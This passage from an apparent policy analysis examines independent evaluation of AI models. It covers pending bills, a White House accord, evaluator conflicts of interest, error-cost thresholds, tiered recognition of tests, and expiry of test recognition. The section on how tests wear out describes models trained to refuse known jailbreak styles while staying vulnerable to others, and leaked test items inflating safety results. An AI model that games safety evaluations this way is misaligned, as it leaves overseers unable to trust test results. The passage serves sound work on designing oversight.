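On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws. The full text was still unpublished ten days later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two proposals from the following weeks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on IVOs for the evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government safety standards. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

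Both proposals would directly control whether a product may be released, so they would rely more on test results than a law that only licenses evaluators would.

Anthropic has circulated its own AI safety bill. Under the bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a severe, near-term risk.

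### The White House accord

While these bills are pending, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business have signed a voluntary pledge, dated 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

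The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Still, it was a change of position for the administration. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they are meant to check are in place. The pledge also sets no date for finishing an audit.

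### A competent evaluator with an unproven method

Kalkar and colleagues centre their discussion of methods on the argument that showing an evaluator applies a method properly does not show that the method can support the claim. A licence for an AI evaluator has the same limitation as a certificate for a medical laboratory, which does not show that the enzyme GLDH reveals liver injury.

Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and a test detects it in only half of those models but never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, an evaluator who runs the test perfectly will clear 95, and five of those will be dangerous. Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. More training for the evaluator would not improve that figure, because the test itself misses half of the dangerous models.

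Forensic science has separate checks for these two problems. In proficiency testing, an examiner analyses samples for which the organisers already know the answer. Laboratories can hide these samples among ordinary cases so that examiners do not take special care with them. "Scientific foundation reviews" examine the evidence for a method, what it can and cannot do, and which conditions affect its use. Kalkar and colleagues want both kinds of check for AI.

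Their other main precedent is nuclear safety. Companies use computer models to predict how a reactor will behave during an accident, and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on judging whether those models are valid includes comparing their predictions with experimental data. This is a useful parallel for severe AI harms because a regulator cannot wait for a series of real accidents. But nuclear engineers can experiment on physical processes they understand well, while AI researchers have much less to compare a test with, apart from partial substitutes such as AI models with planted faults.

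The paper also cites the FDA's guidance on analytical procedures. That guidance corresponds only to analytical validation, so the FDA's qualification programme would be a stronger precedent.

### Dividing the work

Kalkar and colleagues propose that no single organisation should both make the rules and check its own compliance. Their main division of work is as follows:

| Body | Job |
|---|---|
| Standards-setting body | Sets minimum requirements, including approved methods, reporting formats and the treatment of uncertainty |
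| Validation institution | Studies whether methods work and shares materials, protocols and results so that others can repeat the studies |
| Designation and oversight body | Decides which organisations may act as IVOs, for which kinds of work, and inspects what they do |
| IVO | Carries out the evaluation and justifies its choice of method |
| Regulators, courts and insurers | Decide what to do about the findings |

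The designation would cover only a defined category of work. An IVO with a record of assessing AI tutors in schools could not automatically move on to assessing cyberattack risks. Before testing, an IVO would write a plan that sets out the question, the system version, the intended use, the methods and the evidence it needs. Its finding would apply only to that version and use, which amounts to a context of use for a single evaluation.

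An IVO could also report that the evidence was insufficient. Without that option, a company might get a favourable result by withholding information, since the evaluator would have found nothing wrong. If no validated method exists for a question, the IVO would have to say so.

The proposal would introduce these requirements in stages, because many of the bodies do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work. At first, the designation body would assess expertise and quality management, which it can verify now. It would require validated methods as they became available. Until then, a designated IVO might have official status and still rely on an untested method, so it would need to disclose this clearly in its public reports.

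Even the complete system would differ from qualification, because each IVO would justify its own method to the designation body. Two IVOs that used the same cyber range might each have to make the same case for it. The standards body's list of approved methods could avoid this if each entry included a context of use and the evidence for it. Without those, someone could easily apply an approved method to the wrong decision.

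Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI, and two of them run the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation. They therefore stand to benefit from a larger market for evaluations, especially of AI in everyday use. Their distinction between a competent evaluator and a valid method does not depend on that interest.

### How independent are the evaluators?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to those of employees. Two days after news of the plans, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make such work credible. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It lists five conditions:

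- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and payment should not depend on the findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** A company should bring in more than one evaluator, with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after limited redactions, and to speak directly to the company's board.
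- **Protection from retaliation.** A critical finding should not lead to a lawsuit or a loss of funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see.

None of these conditions requires evidence that a test predicts harm. Publishing the methods would at least allow other researchers to examine that evidence.

The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write down such terms. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. For example, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete a checklist, and several organisations, including METR, have started to use it.

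Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the rules on conflicts of interest have serious gaps. The checklist covers jobs that evaluation staff currently hold at the company or a direct competitor, but not a job that ended last month, past consulting or a pending offer. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

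In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR itself disclosed the discussions, so the disagreement is about whether that was enough or whether the person should have stepped aside.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 does not expressly stop one AI company from controlling an organisation that evaluates its rival. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still has a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work because of it. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The Forum's letter is stricter than the standard as Bak-Coleman reads it, because it rules out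 ownership or governance by any frontier AI company.

These examples show that the rules permit conflicts, but not that a conflict changed any result. People involved with the Forum had pointed to AEF-1 in response to an earlier post by Bak-Coleman, and AEF-1 then became the subject of the second post. The September letter also acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that much more work was needed.

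Stricter rules would make skilled evaluators harder to find. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies. A four-year waiting period after leaving a company would exclude some of the people who best understand its systems. In some of these cases, an evaluation organization could let such a person advise on technical matters but not write the conclusions. Under the European regulation, the Commission must consider an expert's recent contracts with any AI provider but does not have to reject the expert because of them.

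### Who chooses the evaluator

An evaluator with no shares in a company may still want more work from that company. Kalkar and colleagues compare this incentive to that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency refused a top rating, a bank could go to another.

Letting a company choose among evaluators can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that tries five evaluators and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). If someone else assigns a single evaluator, the chance is 20%.

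The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign a firm to each audit. The memo argues that Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so Congress should ensure that these agencies can still oversee private auditors effectively.

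Government institutes such as AISI test AI models, so the memo goes too far in saying that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. But the institutes' access usually depends on the company's cooperation, and they cannot review every release.

Companies would choose whether to pay the clearinghouse's fees, so a developer that expected a bad result might stay out. Kalkar and colleagues instead want compulsory fees and a separate fund administrator that would select the IVOs and pay them from those fees. The administrator would pay them for completing agreed stages of the work, whether or not the company liked the results. A company could object to an evaluator that lacked the right skills or had a conflict of interest, but could not pick a replacement.

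Both proposals would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient evaluator, but independently assigned evaluators could still all make the same mistake if they used the same flawed test. A clearinghouse could help with that problem if it also recorded which tests its evaluators used and what happened after each model's release. Those records would give a consortium some of the outcome data it needs.

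### Catastrophic risk and ordinary harms

The Illinois law and most of the federal proposals focus on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to Baker Botts, no incident disclosed by the leading developers has reached that level.

Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus leaves out the harms that people already experience. In one survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. A hospital or an employer needs to know how a system will affect its patients or job applicants, and testing whether the underlying model can help build a weapon does not show this. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an outside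 evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that developers will set the agenda for the whole field, because the current rules are built around the developers' models and main concerns.

Supporters of the narrower focus point to the scale of the possible harm. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations (ARI, 2026) cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and whistleblower accounts as signs of substantial catastrophic risk. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards. The signatories included consumer groups, and the letter also mentioned children's safety when using chatbots and products that endanger users, so they did not treat catastrophic risk and harm to users as alternatives.

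There are also practical reasons to start with severe risks. Courts and existing regulators can deal with many ordinary harms after they occur, but they cannot undo a mass-casualty attack. Skilled evaluators are scarce too. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents considered IVOs most useful where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was inadequate. This finding supports giving priority to catastrophic risks, but it also applies to some uses far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, such as a medical system that could seriously injure one patient at a time.

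Ordinary harms happen often enough for evaluators to count them, which makes it easier to validate a test. An evaluation programme that covered both kinds of harm could first use the ordinary ones to develop its methods for linking scores to outcomes.

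## Setting the bar, and renewing or withdrawing recognition

A regulator that recognised AI tests, not only the organisations that run them, would need a rule for how good a test has to be. Every test gives some wrong results, and making one more sensitive usually produces more false alarms. A review panel therefore has to weigh the harm of clearing a dangerous model against the harm of restricting or delaying a harmless one.

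### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

In a made-up example, 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous capability. Test A detects 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the other 90, so 9 of the 27 models it flags are dangerous. Test B detects 99% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 50% of the rest.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed, on average | 1 | 0.1 |
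| Harmless models flagged | 18 | 45 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 times a false alarm | 68 | 50 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 times a false alarm | 28 | 46 |

Test B is better at the higher ratio and test A at the lower one. Their errors do equal harm overall when a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm. A panel that looked only at overall accuracy would always choose test A, which classifies 81 models correctly, compared with 55 for test B.

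The choice also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 1 model in 100 were dangerous, test B would be better only if a miss were more than 330 times as bad as a false alarm. A panel might therefore prefer test B for the most capable models and test A for the rest.

If a miss is harmful enough, neither test is good enough to clear a model. In the original example, restricting all 100 models without testing them would produce 90 false alarms and no misses. That would do less harm overall than relying on test B if a miss is more than 450 times as harmful as a false alarm.

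Kaur uses the same comparison to work out how many clean answers a safety test needs. If releasing an unsafe model costs L times as much as an unnecessary delay, a regulator should allow the release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. When the odds before testing are O, the result has to multiply them by no more than:

τ = 1 / (L × O)

With L = 100 and even starting odds that the model is unsafe, the test must cut those odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, that takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it takes 92,097. At the original rates, a regulator that started with odds of one unsafe model to nine safe ones would need only about 480 prompts.

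Statistics cannot determine the value of L. Similarly, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that when setting the thresholds that decide which companies need an audit, some people would rather tolerate unnecessary audits and others would rather tolerate missed dangers. Developers and the public may want very different ratios, because delays hurt developers while the public bears much of the harm from missed dangers. A panel could make its choice easier to challenge by publishing the ratio before it sees any results.

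The panel also needs a fixed point of comparison. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most developers' safety frameworks compare a new model with existing AI, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If each of five successive models raised attackers' success rate by 10% over the one before, each increase might look acceptable, but the total would be 61%. Comparing each model with what attackers can do without AI would show the full increase.

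### A publicly set failure rate

In an April proposal, Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, separate the choice of an acceptable risk from its measurement. Their procedure for certifying AI systems has two stages:

1. A public authority fixes the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies, such as variations in wording or noise from a sensor.
2. A tester samples the system's behaviour within that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the published limit.

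Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They compare this with a speed limit, which also allows some accidents in exchange for mobility. They insist that neither engineers nor the companies seeking certification should set the acceptable failure rate. They want public deliberation first. International standards bodies such as ISO could then write the agreed rates into technical standards. No major jurisdiction has begun this process, and Levy and Perl do not say how an authority should run it. Some uses of AI also have no accident record to start from.

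The first stage would be useful for AI safety tests because it shows who made the value judgement, but the second suits them less well. The proposed statistical tool, RoMA, makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often they would cause an error. It assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation. That assumption often fails for language models given text with random typing errors. In one exhaustive check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but they no longer had a formal guarantee.

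RoMA also covers only accidental errors, whereas many safety tests are about deliberate attacks. Very low failure rates are impractical to verify. The proposal calculates its error margin with Hoeffding's inequality, under which a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require more than 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> samples. The proposal gives no measured failure rate for its main example, an automatic braking system.

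A regulator could start with a checkable limit on the test rather than on the model. For example, it could require a test to miss no more than 10% of planted faults of a given kind.

### Recognition in stages

A panel can grant partial recognition. Friends of Cancer Research criticises the FDA's programme as largely an "all-or-nothing determination", in which a biomarker gets no formal standing until the evidence package is complete. The group's 2026 white paper proposes four tiers. The last column of the table lists what each might mean for a cyber range.

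| Tier | Evidence for a biomarker | What companies could use it for | Possible equivalent for a cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The measurement is accurate and repeatable | Collecting data in trials | Several teams get the same scores, so researchers can pool them |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | Early clinical data and a plausible biological link | Exploratory analysis | Early signs that scores reflect real attacking ability, for use in research |
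| 3. Development qualification | An association with the outcome | Lower-risk uses generally, and higher-risk uses within particular drug programmes | Choosing which models need closer study |
| 4. Full qualification | Strong evidence for one context of use | That use, in any drug programme | One stated decision about security or release, by any developer or regulator |

Applicants could enter at whichever tier their evidence supported. The FDA could make smaller improvements now, such as explaining how to extend a biomarker to a related use, but it could not formally grant the tiers until Congress amended section 507.

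Tiers could also let organisations divide the work. At a June briefing reported in Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*, Rasika Kalamegham of the drug company Genentech said that one organisation could contribute what it can and leave the next stage to another. In AI, a government institute might build a cyber range, a second laboratory check whether its results are repeatable, and a consortium collect data on outcomes.

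Recognition at an early tier could become permanent. The white paper does not discuss this risk, allows a biomarker to remain in a tier "where appropriate" and sets no deadline for further evidence. Michael Montalto, now at the drug company Amgen, compared the tiers to accelerated approval for drugs, but many drugs with accelerated approval never reach full approval. An AI company could advertise a good result on an "officially recognised" test without mentioning that the recognition covered only research. A regulator would also find it harder to withdraw recognition once laws and contracts refer to the test.

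Regulators could reduce this risk by giving every tier an end date and putting the permitted use in its name, for example "recognised for selecting models for further study". If the applicant submitted no new evidence by that date, the recognition would lapse.

### How tests wear out

Even a fully recognised test loses value as models improve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists keeping capability assessments valid and reproducible for fast-changing models among the questions on which there is no consensus. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the decline with a simple formula for how well one test task distinguishes between leading models:

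d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the task's difficulty and c is the ability of the leading models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a task that every model solves, or that none can, does not distinguish between models. The last term, z, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far the task has leaked or developers have optimised for it. The test's validity is the sum of d over all the tasks, weighted by importance. In this mathematical model, halving the validity quadruples the variance of the random error in scores. These are assumptions about how tests behave, not measurements, but they separate three problems that need different remedies.

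An evaluation is saturated when models solve nearly all its tasks. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within 18 months of its introduction. Harder replacements are expensive because few experts can write them. Saturation matters more for some uses than for others. Zero Energy can no longer rank the two Astra models by success rate, but a model's success on it is still a reason to tighten security.

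When test items leak into training data, the direction of the error depends on what the test measures. A model that has seen the solutions to a hacking test will look more dangerous than it is, while one that has learned to refuse the exact prompts in a jailbreak test will look safer. If missing a dangerous model does much more harm than flagging a safe one, the leaked jailbreak prompts are the more urgent problem.

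Developers can also optimise for a score without seeing the test items, by training on the test's format or scoring rule. For example, a developer could make a model refuse anything that resembles a known style of jailbreak but leave it vulnerable to other styles. New items in the same style would not expose this weakness, so evaluators would also have to vary the method of attack.

Esposito and Zhang recommend a protected pool of items that the test's owner keeps renewing, with public procedures and independent governance. They argue that publishing the items reduces a test's validity, while publishing the procedures improves it. But new items may be easier or harder than the old ones. Drug developers have the same problem when they change assays. In *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, a US research centre, asks the FDA to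 clarify what "bridging" evidence companies need when they make such a change. The owner of an AI test could test the same models on both the old and new items before retiring the old ones.

### A simulation of private test items

Keeping items private may have side effects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, the media, a regulator, funders and 51 groups of users. Language models made the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders over 40 monthly rounds. Each company's AI had abilities in six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety, and 13 benchmarks scored different mixtures of them. The simulation calculated user satisfaction from the AI's true abilities and each group's assumed needs.

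When the benchmarks changed from public to private items, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on 10 of the 13. It widened in all ten runs on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When fixed rules replaced the language models, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

The clinical benchmark shows why. It mainly measured knowledge, but its private items gave more weight to reasoning than its public items did. The companies had improved at reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it, so their clinical scores rose although users were no more satisfied. When the private items measured the same mixture of abilities as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern. The gap therefore depended on the mixture of abilities, not on secrecy alone.

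This is weak evidence about real tests, because the researchers built the difference between public and private items into the simulation. In the rule-based runs, 93 to 96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, so they provide little evidence about whether private items change what developers build. The results also depended on other choices. With a different starting set of benchmarks, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. When the researchers counted only users who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening.

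The simulation also leaves out the internal safety tests that companies use for release decisions, and it may not apply where a regulator controls access to the market. Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. Still, it gives test owners a reason to check that private items measure the same abilities as the public ones they replace.

### Expiry, retesting and withdrawal

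Under Section 507, set out in the U.S. Code's *Qualification of drug development tools*, the FDA can cancel or change a tool's qualification if it finds that the tool is not appropriate for its stated use, for instance because new information undermines the original evidence. The applicant can ask for a meeting before the decision takes effect, and the FDA must publish the decision. In its 2020 guidance, the FDA adds that it intends to give written reasons and that companies with affected studies would be notified.

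Section 507 does not require the FDA to review a qualified tool at set intervals, so a qualification lasts until the agency acts. This may suit bone density, since bones do not change from one year to the next, but it would suit an AI test poorly because models can overtake a test sooner than its designers expect, as happened with Zero Energy. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever a system changes materially or moves to a new setting, but recognition of a test also needs an end date in case nobody reports such a change.

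An AI regulator should also be able to suspend a test immediately. If the test's jailbreak prompts leaked, developers could release unsafe models based on inflated results while the regulator waited to meet the test's owner. The suspension could apply only to using the test to clear models, so a bad result would still count as a reason for caution.

The table gives sample terms for a cyber range that a regulator has recognised for deciding which models need the tightest security. The numbers are placeholders, and a panel would set the real ones according to how serious each kind of error is.

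| Term | Sample wording | Nearest FDA rule |
|---|---|---|
| Version limits | Recognition covers one numbered version of the range and the listed models, tools and starting access. After any change to the range, the owner must run both versions on at least three models. | The original applicant can change a tool by submitting a new plan. A new context of use needs a new letter of intent. |
| Expiry date | Recognition ends after 12 months unless the regulator renews it on new evidence. | None |
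| Events that force retesting | A developer retests after a major change to a model, its tools or its safeguards. The regulator reviews the range if items leak, every leading model solves it, or attackers or defenders change their methods. | No fixed list, but new information can lead to a change |
| Incident reports | Developers report serious cyber incidents within 30 days, with the model's score and the safeguards in use. The regulator adds the results of random audits of low-scoring models. | No reporting duty in section 507 |
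| Grounds for withdrawal | The range misses more dangerous models than the published limit allows, other teams cannot reproduce its scores, or its owner concealed leaks or conflicts of interest. | The tool is not appropriate for its context of use |
| Procedure | The regulator may suspend the range at once for clearing models. It publishes its reasons and hears the owner before a final decision. | Written reasons, a meeting on request before the change takes effect, and publication |
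| Earlier results | Security measures stay in place until the developer provides better evidence. The regulator reviews every model that avoided them because of a low score. | Affected companies discuss with the FDA what action, if any, their studies need |
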